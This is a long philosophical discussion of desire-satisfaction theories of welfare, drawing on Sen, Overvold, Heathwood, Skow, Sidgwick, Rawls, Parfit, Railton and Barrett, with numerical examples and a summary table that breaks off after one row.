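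We could offer Adam the same amounts of money outside the game, but he may care how he gets them. He might not mind getting a dollar from a machine but resent getting only a dollar because Eve played Hawk. As with Sen's last apple, a theorist can't tell from the choices alone whether to treat these as the same outcome. Lehtinen concludes that we can learn about people's payoffs from their separate choices only by making psychological assumptions, which the approach was supposed to avoid. He adds that theorists seldom carry out such tests. They usually write down a plausible payoff table, and Binmore says in *Playing Fair* that he takes the players' preferences as already known.

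Most games also lack a move that is better whatever the other player does. Darcy has to work out how Elizabeth will answer before he decides whether to speak. Game theorists call this method backward induction. Binmore wrote in 1996 that any behaviour in a game like this fits backward induction "if we are allowed to fill in the payoffs after the event". He doubts that the method is rational, and he did not regard this point as a defence of it. Lehtinen asks why an argument from revealed preference should then be acceptable in the prisoner's dilemma.

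Lehtinen would treat payoffs as representing the preferences behind people's choices. He keeps Binmore's rule that nobody may change the payoffs once the analysis has begun, and he agrees that these preferences need not be selfish.

We can test game theory without knowing anyone's payoffs beforehand if we can watch people play several versions of the same game. In *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, Ray and Zhou (2000) worked out what conditions observed outcomes must meet for backward induction to explain them in games where people move in turn and know each other's preferences. Suppose we have seen Elizabeth refuse when Darcy proposes, and have seen him stay silent when he knows she can only refuse. If backward induction holds, he should also stay silent when she is free to accept.

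In Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy proposes to Elizabeth, and she refuses. Her refusal doesn't show that he failed to pursue what he wanted, because he was wrong about what she wanted and expected her to accept. Weibull (2000) makes the general point in *Testing game theory* that experiments which seem to refute game theory usually refute only a combination of assumptions about what people prefer, what they know and whether they are rational.

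## Whether getting what you want is the same as being well off

If Elizabeth had accepted Darcy's first proposal, he would have got what he most wanted, but he might still have been worse off, since the marriage could have made him miserable. According to the desire theory of welfare, a person's life goes well for them to the extent that their wants are satisfied. A desire theorist can accept that the marriage might have been bad for Darcy, but has to explain this by pointing to other wants that the marriage would have frustrated.

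Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out the simplest version of the theory in three claims:

- When a person wants something for its own sake and gets it, this is good in itself for that person. When the person does not get it, this is bad in itself.
- The satisfaction of a want is as good for the person as the want is strong, and its frustration is as bad as the want is strong.
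- The welfare in a life, or in part of a life, is the sum of these goods and bads.

If s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of the wants that are satisfied, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of those that are frustrated, then

welfare = (s₁ + s₂ + …) − (f₁ + f₂ + …)

A man at an open-air concert wants to hear the music (strength 6), to have his friend beside him (strength 4), and to be warm (strength 3). The band plays and the friend comes, but the night is cold, so his welfare is 6 + 4 − 3 = 7. He also wanted to catch the bus there, but that doesn't count because the theory counts only wants for ultimate ends, and he wanted the bus only as a means.

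In Heathwood's version, people benefit from getting a thing only if they still want it while they are getting it. Someone who wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when he no longer cares, gains nothing. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, states a version without this requirement, and multiplies the strength of each want by how long the person has it. The two versions give different results for the dying mother whose son will thrive after her death. In Skow's version, her want already adds to her welfare in her last weeks because it is true that he will thrive, while in Heathwood's it adds nothing because she will be dead when he does.

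We cannot use the utilities of the woman in the café in place of these strengths. We gave water a utility of 0 only for convenience, but the desire theory needs a real zero to separate lives with more satisfaction than frustration from lives with less. It also needs a unit that stays the same from one year to the next.

"People pursue what they want" is a tautology if "want" has its broad sense, but "people are better off when they get what they want" is not. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for people, can accept the first statement and reject the second without misunderstanding either. Heathwood himself thinks the simple theory is "probably false", because it counts wants about matters remote from the person's own life. Someone could make the theory true by defining "welfare" as the satisfaction of wants, but we would then need another word for what we mean when we ask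 whether the marriage would have been good for Darcy.

### The satisfaction or the thing wanted

A girl wants snow at Christmas, and it snows. On Heathwood's theory, known as the satisfaction version, the combination of her wanting snow and its snowing is good for her. On the rival object version, the snow itself is good for her because she wants it.

If the man goes to work to keep a home with his daughter, the object version implies that the home is good for him. His ultimate end is then the same as his good, but other people's good consists of quite different things, which need have nothing in common except that somebody wants them. The satisfaction version implies that one kind of thing is good for everybody, but the man isn't pursuing it, since he wants a home and not a satisfied want. This is consistent, because a thing can be good for people who aren't aiming at it, but it means that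 a defender of the satisfaction version can't argue that satisfaction must be good because everyone pursues it.

The versions also differ about whether it is worth acquiring new wants. If a drug would give a man a strong and lasting want for a certain stone in his garden to stay where it is, the satisfaction version implies that he would gain by taking it, as long as nobody moved the stone. This is hard to believe, although people do something similar when they take up crosswords. On the object version, the stone's position is worth nothing to him now, and the drug would only change what is good for him. But the object version also has the odd implication that the son's thriving, by itself, is good for his dead mother. On the satisfaction version, the good at least includes a fact about her, that she wanted him to thrive.

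### Sen's rational fool

Economists who infer people's wants from their choices have sometimes inferred their welfare too. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, calls this "definitional egoism". If you take one thing when you could have had another, the economist assigns a higher utility to the thing you took, and then treats utility as a measure of your own interests. Unless you choose inconsistently, you will appear to serve your own interests whether you are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". Assigning the utility number is harmless, as we saw with the woman in the café, but it is a mistake to assume without further argument that a number which records what she chooses also measures how well off she is.

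Sen thought that economists expected too much of a single preference ordering. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes a passage in which he lists four things that a person's one ordering is supposed to do: reflect the person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done, and describe his actual choices. Sen adds that someone who had no use for these distinctions could choose consistently and still "be a bit of a fool".

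The four rankings can easily differ. A man with a free evening can go to a party, finish his tax return, or visit a colleague in hospital. He would enjoy the party most. Finishing the tax return would best serve his interests, because he will be fined if it is late. He thinks he ought to visit the colleague, and he does. An economist who saw only that choice would put the visit at the top of all four rankings.

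Sen distinguished two kinds of concern for other people, sympathy and commitment, with an example quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012). Your concern is sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, and commitment if it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. With sympathy, a person's welfare rises and falls with someone else's. Commitment, Sen wrote, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", because a committed person may choose what is worse for herself.

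Sen also said that action from sympathy is in an important sense egoistic, since the sympathetic person is pleased by other people's pleasure. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that this does not mean she acts in order to be pleased. Sympathy can be just a feeling, as when someone is glad that a friend has recovered, though she did nothing to help. Peacock concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for choosing, not in how much welfare she expects from the choice. A committed act may therefore happen to leave her better off, but we can't infer this from the fact that she chose it, so Sen's distinction between choice and welfare still holds.

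To make room for commitment, Sen suggested that people also rank their preference rankings. Someone who prefers lamb to vegetables may wish that he preferred vegetables, and may order them for that reason. Sen admitted that economists could not learn how common commitment is just by observing choices, and would also have to use introspection and discussion. Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees that many different considerations influence choice, but would keep a single notion of preference and study what determines it. This is simpler, and as long as nobody treats the single ranking as a measure of welfare, it doesn't reopen the gap Sen wanted to close between economists' language and ordinary speech. If a sense of duty can help determine what a person prefers, we need a separate argument to show that getting what she prefers is good for her.

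### Overvold's argument from self-sacrifice

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that some desire theorists had ruled out self-sacrifice by definition. He was criticizing the theory that the act most in a person's interest is the one he would most want to do, all things considered, if fully informed. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, quotes Overvold's main example. A man who is not rich wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. After careful thought, he takes his own life, disguising it as an accident, so that they will receive his life insurance. The sons finish their education and lead happy lives.

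Surely this man sacrificed himself. But the theory implies that he did not, and Overvold's argument extends to every other case:

1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, is informed about the consequences, and ends up worse off than he would have been if he had done something else.
2. What a person does voluntarily is what he most wants to do.
3. What an informed person most wants to do is what is best for him.
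4. So an informed person who acts voluntarily never ends up worse off than he would have been if he had done something else.
5. So nobody ever sacrifices himself.

Overvold uses "want" in the broad sense, which makes the second step true by definition. This is his reply to the objection that people sometimes act from duty and not because they want to. The third step is the theory he is attacking, and he rejects it because people do sacrifice themselves. Richard Brandt, whose earlier theory was one of Overvold's targets, came to agree with him. Overvold's remedy was to count only wants that concern the person himself.

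Some apparent sacrifices are not real ones. If guilt over keeping his money would leave a man worse off than giving it to charity, he gives up nothing overall by donating it. Heathwood accepts this. He also accepts that the father's act was a genuine sacrifice, but he thinks the desire theory can allow for that.

### Later wants

Heathwood replies that there are two ways to work out which life is best for someone. We can describe the possible lives to him and ask which one he now prefers, or we can examine each life ourselves and add up how well it would satisfy the wants he would have while living it. Overvold's third step follows from the first method, but the simple theory uses the second.

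A numerical example shows the difference. A woman gives all her savings to pay for a stranger's operation. Her want to help him has a strength of 10, but she will soon stop thinking about him. Over the years she will want many things that the money could have bought, and these wants have a total strength of 60. Suppose that keeping the money would satisfy all of these later wants and giving it away will frustrate them all.

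| | Present want | Later wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives the money away | +10 | −60 | −50 |
| She keeps the money | −10 | +60 | +50 |

She knows all this, but the thought of those later wants moves her less than the thought of the stranger. She gives the money away because that is what she most wants to do, and she is worse off by 100. The father has no later frustrations, because he dies. With the same numbers, his early death would be worth 10 to him and a long life 60 − 10 = 50, so he too would choose what was worse for him.

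Heathwood thinks someone could vividly understand these totals and still prefer the lower one, though Overvold's supporters might deny this. People put off going to the dentist when they know perfectly well that they will regret it. Weakness of will isn't the only reason someone might prefer the lower total. Heathwood imagines an evil genius who gives a good Samaritan two options. She can have a life of luxury, and a taste for it, while everyone else is miserable, or a life of toil that she will hate while everyone else flourishes. The genius will also remove any wants she would later have about how other people are doing. She can see that luxury would satisfy more of her wants, but she chooses toil.

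Another of Heathwood's reasons for adding up satisfactions is that people change their minds about their lives. If the best life were the one a person preferred when asked, the same whole life could be good for him one day and bad for him the next.

His reply relies on wants that people will have later, so he also considers a sacrifice that is over in one evening. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen instead because she thinks it is right. She stays all evening, so it seems she most wants to be there. It may then seem to follow that she gets more satisfaction there than she would have got at the disco.

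This does not follow, because we have to judge the disco by the wants she would have had there. Suppose that at the soup kitchen her want to be there had a strength of 8 and her want to be dancing had a strength of 6, for a total of 2. At the disco, with the music playing, her want to be dancing might have risen to 12 and her want to be at the soup kitchen fallen to 3, for a total of 9. She would then have given up 7 by doing what she most wanted. If her wants had stayed at 8 and 6, her total at the disco would have been −2, and the theory implies that she lost nothing by volunteering. Heathwood finds this acceptable, because the volunteer would have spent the evening at the disco wishing she were somewhere else, and because she can deserve praise without having made a sacrifice.

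It is less convincing when the want comes purely from duty. It seems wrong to say that the man who gave away the last slice of pizza lost nothing just because his sense of duty was stronger than his craving. In his later paper on which desires are relevant to well-being, Heathwood argued that desire theorists should be interested in wants in the narrow sense. Overvold's argument then fails in a different place, because its second step is true only of wants in the broad sense, while its third would now be about wants in the narrow sense. But the theory of welfare then uses "want" differently from the definition of the ultimate end.

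### Wanting to be badly off

The woman who gave away her savings accepted being worse off in order to help someone, but she did not want to be worse off. A man who feels guilty about past crimes, however, may want to suffer, and may take a dull, exhausting job to punish himself. If he becomes miserable, he has got what he wanted, and it is hard to see how that could be good for him.

Heathwood answers that the man is badly off because so many of his other wants are frustrated. Being bored, for example, is partly wanting to be doing something else. Satisfying his want to suffer makes him somewhat better off, but this must count for less than his frustrations. Otherwise he would not be badly off, and the want would not be satisfied.

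But it seems the want to be badly off could be stronger than the frustrations. Skow describes someone who wants a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather, and gets so little of this that these wants together contribute −6 to his welfare. He also wants, with a strength of 10 and for its own sake, to have a welfare below zero. If this want is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, which is above zero, so the want is not satisfied. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, which is below zero, so the want is satisfied. Either way there is a contradiction, and critics conclude that the desire theory is false, because someone could surely have these wants.

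A desire theorist might deny that anyone could want to be badly off. Heathwood points out that a similar contradiction arises without any mention of welfare if a man's only want is that none of his wants be satisfied. Whatever solves that puzzle, he says, should solve this one too. Skow agrees that we can simply deny that anyone has that peculiar want, but he thinks it is much harder to deny that a man full of self-loathing wants to be badly off. In his example, someone wants to be badly off with strength 10 but is eating peanuts that he wants with strength 20. His welfare is 20 − 10 = 10, and there is no contradiction. As he eats, his want for peanuts weakens, and when its strength falls below 10 the contradiction appears. The theorist would then have to say that he stops wanting to be badly off at that moment, even though he would insist that only his appetite had changed.

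Skow's solution is to let wants be satisfied to a degree, from 1 for complete satisfaction to −1 for complete frustration. A want then contributes its strength multiplied by this degree. Call the man's welfare W and the degree to which he has his wish to be badly off d. Then

W = −6 + 10d

The worse off he is, the more fully his wish is satisfied. In the simplest case, welfare at any moment can range from −M to M, and d falls steadily from 1 to −1 as welfare rises, so that d = −W/M. Putting this into the equation gives

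W = −6M / (M + 10)

If M is 20, his welfare is −4 and his wish is satisfied to degree 0.2. This is consistent, because −6 + 10 × 0.2 = −4. The wish makes him slightly better off than he would be without it, but he is still badly off.

The fall doesn't have to be steady, because Skow shows that there is always a consistent answer as long as d changes without a jump. But he has to deny that anyone could have a wish to be badly off that is completely satisfied whenever their welfare is below zero and not satisfied at all otherwise. He also has no general account of degrees of satisfaction. If a runner wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes a minute longer, Skow suspects that her want is partly satisfied, but he can't say how slow she would have to be before her time counted against her. For people who think that a want is either satisfied or not, he offers another version, in which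 welfare depends on how close a person's wants are to being satisfied. His proposal removes the contradiction, but both versions change the simple theory.

### Harmful, base and pointless wants

The more common complaint about the simple theory is that people often want things that are bad for them. According to Heathwood, Robert Adams called this "the gravest disadvantage of the theory", and James Griffin thought the objection was "overwhelming". In Heathwood's general version of the argument, the simple theory implies that satisfying any want makes the person better off, but satisfying some wants does not, so the theory is false.

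His answer depends on a distinction between two ways something can be bad for a person. It is bad in itself if a life containing it is worse for her than an otherwise identical life without it. It is bad all things considered if the life she would lead with it is worse than the life she would lead without it.

A thirsty man drinks from a river, not knowing that it is polluted, and falls ill. If quenching his thirst adds 5 to his welfare and the wants that his illness frustrates take away 30, the simple theory implies that drinking was bad for him all things considered. It also implies that quenching his thirst was good in itself. Heathwood defends this by comparing only the first few minutes, before the illness begins, when the man is better off than he would have been with a parched throat. The same reasoning applies to someone who avoids the dentist and gets toothache.

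Artificial wants often fade once people satisfy them. A man sees a gadget advertised late at night, orders it, and no longer wants it when it arrives. Heathwood holds that getting what you want benefits you only if you still want it once you have it, so on his view the gadget does not improve the man's life. If the man is still pleased with it months later, Heathwood sees no reason to deny that it was good for him, unless he needed the money for something else.

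This distinction deals well with harmful wants, but it helps less with wants that seem bad or worthless in themselves, because satisfying them may cause the person no later frustration. Fred Feldman describes a terrorist who wants nothing more than to see children suffer, and who makes them suffer. The simple theory implies that his life is going very well for him. Heathwood accepts this, but he denies that it makes the terrorist's life admirable or gives other people a reason to let him continue. He thinks we are outraged partly because such a terrible person is doing so well, and a theory on which the terrorist was badly off could not explain that.

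John Rawls imagines a man whose only want is to count blades of grass. Heathwood says that this man's life lacks excellence, which is different from welfare, and that we could easily harm him by making him stop. Heathwood makes a similar point about two brothers in a dentist's waiting room, one enjoying the piped music and the other listening to Mozart on headphones. If they want what they are hearing equally strongly and enjoy it equally, he sees no reason to think that one is better off, even if Mozart's music is better.

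Critics may suspect that Heathwood could dismiss any counterexample by saying that something other than welfare is missing. He replies that philosophers regularly distinguish welfare from virtue and achievement, and that he isn't protecting the theory from every objection, since he thinks a different objection probably refutes it. The suspicion has more force for the man who counts grass than for the terrorist. We can explain our reaction to the terrorist by what he does to others. But someone who loved the grass counter would probably wish, for his sake, that he had other interests. Heathwood would answer that we want the people we love to achieve things as well as to be well off. He may be right, but the example doesn't show which of these wishes we'd have, and critics who think we'd be wishing for the man's welfare have no reason to change their minds. Many of them conclude that only the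 wants people would have if fully informed can count toward their welfare.

In *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2005), Heathwood argues that welfare consists in the perceived satisfaction of people's actual wants, not corrected ones. On this view, the woman who sent family photographs to her brother would gain nothing from their arrival while she believed they were lost. If they were lost but a clerk told her they had arrived, she would be better off for believing him, although she had not got what she wanted.

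## Whether correcting or restricting wants makes the definition circular

A woman badly wants a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that she has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Heathwood uses an example like this to explain why many desire theorists refuse to count every want. A theorist who excludes her want for the pie can say that she would no longer want it if she knew about the allergy, which is a claim about her psychology. But if he says that the want doesn't count because the pie would be bad for her, his theory holds that people are well off when they satisfy the wants that it is good for them to satisfy. That definition is circular because it relies on the idea it is meant to explain.

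Other restrictions can fail in the same way. We can test a restriction by asking whether someone who had no idea what was good for anybody could still pick out the wants that count.

### Wanting with a perfect forecast

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, started from Hobbes's remark that each man calls good whatever he desires. He considered only what a man wants for its own sake and for himself. An obvious objection is that people often want things they know are bad for them on the whole, such as champagne sure to disagree with them. A follower of Hobbes can reply that the drinker will dislike the later effects, which he foresees but doesn't yet feel, more than he now wants the champagne.

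Sidgwick grants this reply but raises two further difficulties. First, a thing can disappoint someone even apart from its effects, like the legendary Dead Sea apple that turns to dust and ashes when eaten. So a man's wanting something shows only that it seems good to him. Second, the strength of his want is a poor measure of how good he thinks the thing is. A prudent man tries not to want fine weather or great wealth when he can do nothing to get them, but he doesn't think them any less good.

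Sidgwick therefore proposed that the desirable is what a person would desire if he thought he could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. To define a person's good on the whole, Sidgwick extended the forecast to the consequences of everything the person could do. The person has to feel these consequences in imagination as well as know them, since the drinker already knows them and wants the champagne anyway.

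Sidgwick's full definition of "desirable" says that people would desire such things "with strength proportioned to the degree of desirability", which looks circular. But we can take this to mean that a thing is more desirable the more strongly an informed person would want it. Sidgwick said that the resulting notion of good is "entirely interpretable in terms of fact, actual or hypothetical". Someone with no idea what was good for people could apply it, at least in principle.

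Sidgwick went on to prefer a different account, on which a person's ultimate good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit (1984) remarks that people who quote the earlier formula seldom notice this. Requiring harmony with reason may make the definition circular again. If a desire is in harmony with reason only when its object is good for the person, we need to know what is good for him before we can apply the definition.

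John Rawls's version, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), compares whole plans of life. A person's good depends on the plan he would choose after careful reflection, knowing the relevant facts and what it would be like to carry out each plan. He is looking for the course that would, in words Heathwood quotes from Rawls, "best realize his more fundamental desires". Suppose a student wants to go out tonight and also wants to become a surgeon. Even if full information wouldn't weaken her want to go out, her good depends on which plan she would choose for her life, and that plan may require staying home.

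If the "relevant" facts include the fact that friendship is good for people, an informed person may want friendship because he knows it is good for him, and the definition is circular again. Parfit points out that someone who thinks certain things are good for people regardless of what they want could then accept the formula. Desire theorists therefore usually allow only facts that involve no values, such as how the pie would affect the woman.

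But an informed person may still want strange things. Parfit supposes that Rawls's man who counts blades of grass knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics, and still prefers counting. Heathwood reports a suspicion that theorists who expect information to change such a man's preference are unconsciously assuming that it removes any want for something not worth getting. That assumption would make their theory circular. A theorist could reply that no real person would keep counting grass once he knew the facts. Parfit thinks this reply is inadequate, because a theorist who admits that the imaginary man's informed wants could be bad for him has already given up the theory.

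### The struggling artist and the caviar

Sidgwick noticed that a man who never regrets his choices may still have chosen badly, because those choices may have changed what he wants. We think it worse for him to live and die as "a contented pig" if he could have been something better. Sidgwick therefore defines a person's good on the whole as what he would want now if he were informed, before his choices have changed him.

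Checking a definition against cases we feel sure about is not circular, since we would test a definition of "bachelor" in the same way. Sidgwick's reasoning would therefore not be circular even if he assumed what is good for the man and then adjusted the formula to fit. The difficulty is instead that a person's earlier and later selves can disagree even when both know all the facts.

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's tastes. Voorhoeve considers the preferences Paul would have after ideal deliberation with full information, and measures them with lotteries on a scale from 0 to 1, as we did with the woman in the café. As an artist, Paul gives 0.8 to his present life and 0.3 to life as a successful banker. If he becomes that banker, he will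 give the banker's life 1.

Sidgwick's formula favours art if we apply it today, but banking if we apply it after Paul has changed. More information won't resolve the conflict, because he is fully informed both times. It would be circular to call the artist the better judge because art is better for Paul, since we would be using the idea of his good to decide which of his wants define it. Voorhoeve concludes that every measure of welfare based on satisfying preferences has serious drawbacks, and suggests using a list of goods that people with very different ideas of welfare can all recognise.

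James Griffin's caviar example raises a different problem. He agreed that he would want many different things if he fully appreciated everything he could want. "You would do me no favour by giving me caviar now", he wrote, unless it was part of some training for his palate. Suppose a fully informed Griffin would love caviar because he would know vividly what connoisseurs taste in it. The formula then implies that caviar is good for the actual Griffin, who would rather not have it. Giving it to him would satisfy a want he would have if fully informed, but he would get nothing out of it.

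### An adviser who knows everything

*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes a remedy from Peter Railton's 1986 paper on moral realism. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and perfect skill in choosing means to his ends. He calls the resulting person A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were about to be in A's place, so what A+ wants for himself no longer matters.

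The conditional fallacy in that title is, roughly, the mistake of explaining a fact about someone by what would be true under conditions that would change that fact. A traveller lost in a strange city would benefit from a map, but if he were fully informed, he would know the streets and wouldn't want one. Railton's A+ doesn't need a map either, but he can want A to have one. Likewise, an informed Griffin can love caviar without wanting it served to his former self.

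Heathwood states the view in terms of what the adviser would want the person to get. This avoids one difficulty with Railton's wording, since an insomniac would benefit from sleep, but strongly wanting it might make them sleep worse.

Either way, nothing guarantees that the adviser will be kind. Heathwood imagines that Griffin's adviser finds Griffin's ignorance pathetic and thinks, "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me". The adviser has the facts right and reasons correctly from what he wants, so the theory would imply that being shot is good for Griffin.

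An obvious answer is to require a benevolent adviser, one whose "sole aim is to advance the well-being of the advisee", a phrase Heathwood takes from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Heathwood objects that this appears viciously circular. On this definition, what is good for you is what an informed person who wants what is good for you would want you to get. If we replace the second "what is good for you" with its definition, we get another informed person who wants what is good for you, and so on. We never reach a description that someone with no idea of your good could use.

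We could define benevolence without mentioning your good by saying that the adviser wants as many of your wants as possible satisfied, with stronger wants counting for more. This removes the circularity but makes the adviser largely unnecessary. He would warn the woman against the pie because her illness would frustrate many later wants, but a theory that added up her satisfactions and frustrations would give the same result without him. Alternatively, the adviser could want whatever he believes is good for you. If his belief can be mistaken, something other than his belief determines your good. If it can't be mistaken, his information gives him no standard for forming it.

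The blog post *Ideal Decisions* (2005) raises a similar doubt about advisers who give good advice. It finds it plausible that what an ideally rational and informed version of a person would choose is best for that person, but favors the view that the adviser would choose it because it is good for them, rather than that his choice makes it good. It concludes that the person's real reason for doing a thing is whatever reason the adviser had for choosing it. If the adviser wants the woman to avoid the pie because it would make her ill, then the illness is her reason to avoid it, and his wanting her to avoid it adds nothing. This doesn't make Railton's theory circular, since the adviser can think about illness without thinking about welfare. But it suggests that an adviser may reliably identify what is good for someone without being what makes it good.

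### The stranger who recovers

Information doesn't solve every problem with counting all wants. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit knowing. Parfit finds it implausible that the cure makes his own life go better, though he got what he wanted and was not mistaken about anything. Mark Lukas disagrees in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (2010), where he defends a theory that counts every want. Most desire theorists would rather find a way to exclude this one.

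Parfit considers counting only wants about one's own life, which he calls the Success Theory. It isn't always clear which wants these are. An exile who can't communicate with his children might say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit replies that this is not really a want about his own life. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. If an avalanche kills one of the exile's children, the Success Theory implies that this is not bad for him. But if his children fail because of mistakes he made in raising them, this is bad for him because he wanted to be a successful parent, even if he never hears of it or it happens after he dies.

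The dying mother who changed her will wants her son to thrive. On the Success Theory, his thriving is not in itself good for her, but it may be good for her to have been a mother whose plans for him worked. This distinction is not circular as long as we can draw it without asking what affects her welfare, though it is tempting to ask that in borderline cases.

Overvold drew a sharper line by counting a want only if it is for something that logically could not happen at a given time unless the person existed then. Parfit's want to eat dinner counts because he must exist to eat it, but his want for the stranger to recover doesn't, because the stranger could recover even if Parfit didn't exist. Overvold also required the person to be fully informed and the wants to be rational. The existence test allows for self-sacrifice, because the wants that move a person to act may include some that don't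 count towards that person's interest. The test uses no idea of what is good for anybody, so it is not circular.

Overvold's restriction seems to exclude some wants that it should count, though. Heathwood objects that some people want their team to win as intently as they want anything for themselves, and that it is hard to deny that a win is good for them. Overvold could answer that the fan's enjoyment of the win still counts, because he can't enjoy it without existing. But then the win is only a means to what is good for the fan, even though he wanted it for its own sake. The restriction also lets in too much. A person can't do her duty unless she exists, so doing it counts as good for her if she wants to do it, even when she has to give up a great deal.

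Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (*Ergo*, 2025) makes this last objection and proposes a different restriction. Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds the person for whose sake someone has it. A father who strongly wants his daughter to win an award may want it for her sake or for his own, though the award and the strength of his desire are the same in both cases. Barrett writes D(A, x, s, t) to mean that A desires x with strength s for the sake of t. Something is then good for A to the extent that A wants it, as an end, for A's own sake.

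Someone might suggest that the father's ultimate ends differ in the two cases, because he wants the award as a means to his daughter's happiness in one and to his own pride in the other. Barrett replies that if a friend's child is in danger, you can want the child to be safe for the child's sake or for your friend's, and want it as an end either way. He concludes that this difference is probably a basic feature of desire that nothing else explains.

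Barrett's restriction fits most of the cases well. You would normally want the stranger to recover for his own sake, so his recovery doesn't benefit you. A parent can want her child to be safe partly for her own sake, as when she asks him to wear a helmet "for me". If you wanted a stranger's recovery for your own sake, without any bond to explain it, Barrett would treat this want as bizarre, like wanting to count grass, and leave it to other restrictions.

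The restriction would be circular if wanting something "for my own sake" just meant wanting something that is good for me. Barrett answers that wanting something for my own sake is a fact about my psychology, and that I can want something for your sake that isn't good for you. A critic might say that wanting something for my own sake means wanting it because I think it is good for me. Barrett doubts that even this would be strictly circular, because the theory would mention only my thought about what is good. He also argues that people don't always have that thought when they want something for someone's sake. A parent could tell a grown-up child who lives a happy life of debauchery, "I want you to be virtuous for your sake, even if it makes you worse off."

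This example answers the critic, but it also raises a problem for Barrett's theory. A man could say that he wants to be honest for his own sake, even though honesty will make him worse off. Barrett's theory implies that becoming honest is good for him in itself. Barrett accepts this, comparing it to achieving any other personal project, and he can add that the man may lose more than he gains. But the man may mean that honesty is no part of how well off he is, and if the parent's remark makes sense, the man's seems to as well.

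Paul Forrester's *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (2023) instead requires people to be aware that they have got what they want. Forrester discusses Shelly Kagan's example of someone who wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. If the number is prime, the person's experience is no different, and Forrester agrees with Kagan that it does him no good. An awareness requirement also excludes Parfit's stranger, and it isn't circular, since we can tell what someone is aware of without knowing what is good for him. But many people find it hard to accept its implication that a husband whose wife has an affair is no worse off if he never finds out and the affair never affects anything else he cares about.

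Griffin (1998), in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’*, shows that deciding which wants count is much easier if one starts from a list of goods. He wants people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish, but he doesn't think their flourishing will make his own life better. He can exclude this want because its satisfaction doesn't fall under happiness, knowledge, accomplishment, personal relations or anything else on the list. To draw up the list, however, he has to identify what enhances life. A desire theorist who used the list to decide which wants count would no longer be explaining a person's good by that person's wants.

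### Only the wants that attract

In his paper on which desires are relevant to well-being, Heathwood rejects restrictions based on information or on what a want is about. He would count only wants in the narrow sense, and this restriction explains why the man who gave away the last slice of pizza lost something.

This restriction also explains a case in which someone wants to protect his own interests. In Heathwood's example, a smoker gives up cigarettes, craves them for a month, and then dies suddenly from an unrelated cause, so he gets no later benefit from quitting. In the broad sense, he most wants not to smoke, and he gets that all month, but he would say the month was terrible. If only attraction counts, the month was bad because it was full of frustrated cravings.

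Fred Feldman's example of a museum visitor, Lois, shows why the strength of a want matters too. She overhears people saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by the dinosaur on display. She agrees, and would pay more to avoid being eaten by it than for almost anything else she wants that day. If we measured her want by her choices, it would be one of her strongest, and satisfying it would greatly benefit her. But she knows dinosaurs are extinct, so the thought hardly moves her. Heathwood concludes that she gains nothing from having overheard the conversation.

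Parfit describes a harder case, in which he injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you will always have ready. Neither the desire nor the drug will be pleasant or painful. If we add up satisfied wants, the addiction makes you much better off. Parfit points out that we can't simply exclude wants you would rather not have, because that would exclude the desire for great pain to stop, which the person in pain would also rather not have. He prefers to count only what people want for their lives as a whole, or for large parts of them. This gives the right result for the addict, but Heathwood worries about people who never form such wants, or can't.

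Heathwood answers that Parfit's addict seems disposed to take the drug, like the man who turns on radios, but not attracted to it. He thinks that if the drug did attract the addict and had no bad effects, it would benefit him, as a new hobby would.

The restriction to attraction isn't circular, because Heathwood describes attraction in terms of enthusiasm, appeal and viewing something with pleasure, and a person can feel all of these towards a thing without thinking it good for him. The woman could find the cherry pie just as attractive after learning about her allergy, so the restriction doesn't exclude her want for it. Heathwood has to rely instead on the later wants that her illness would frustrate. The restriction doesn't exclude Parfit's want for the stranger to recover either, since sympathy can make a recovery genuinely attractive. For that case, Heathwood relies on a separate awareness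 requirement.

Heathwood also considers whether he has excluded too much. He imagines a being that plays chess to win but feels no enthusiasm for winning and wouldn't mind losing. It wants to win in the broad sense, but Heathwood holds that winning does it no good, and that nothing else could. He thinks people who disagree are probably picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who seems unemotional but does find some things appealing. Heathwood's verdict is plausible for a being that really is indifferent to everything, but it means that choices alone can't show how well off anyone is.

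Most of these repairs avoid circularity, but each has a cost:

| Repair | What it fixes | Is it circular? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count what a fully informed person would want | Wants based on ignorance, such as the want for the pie | No, if the information leaves out what is good for the person | Implies that caviar benefits someone who would get nothing out of it; may still count the want to count grass |
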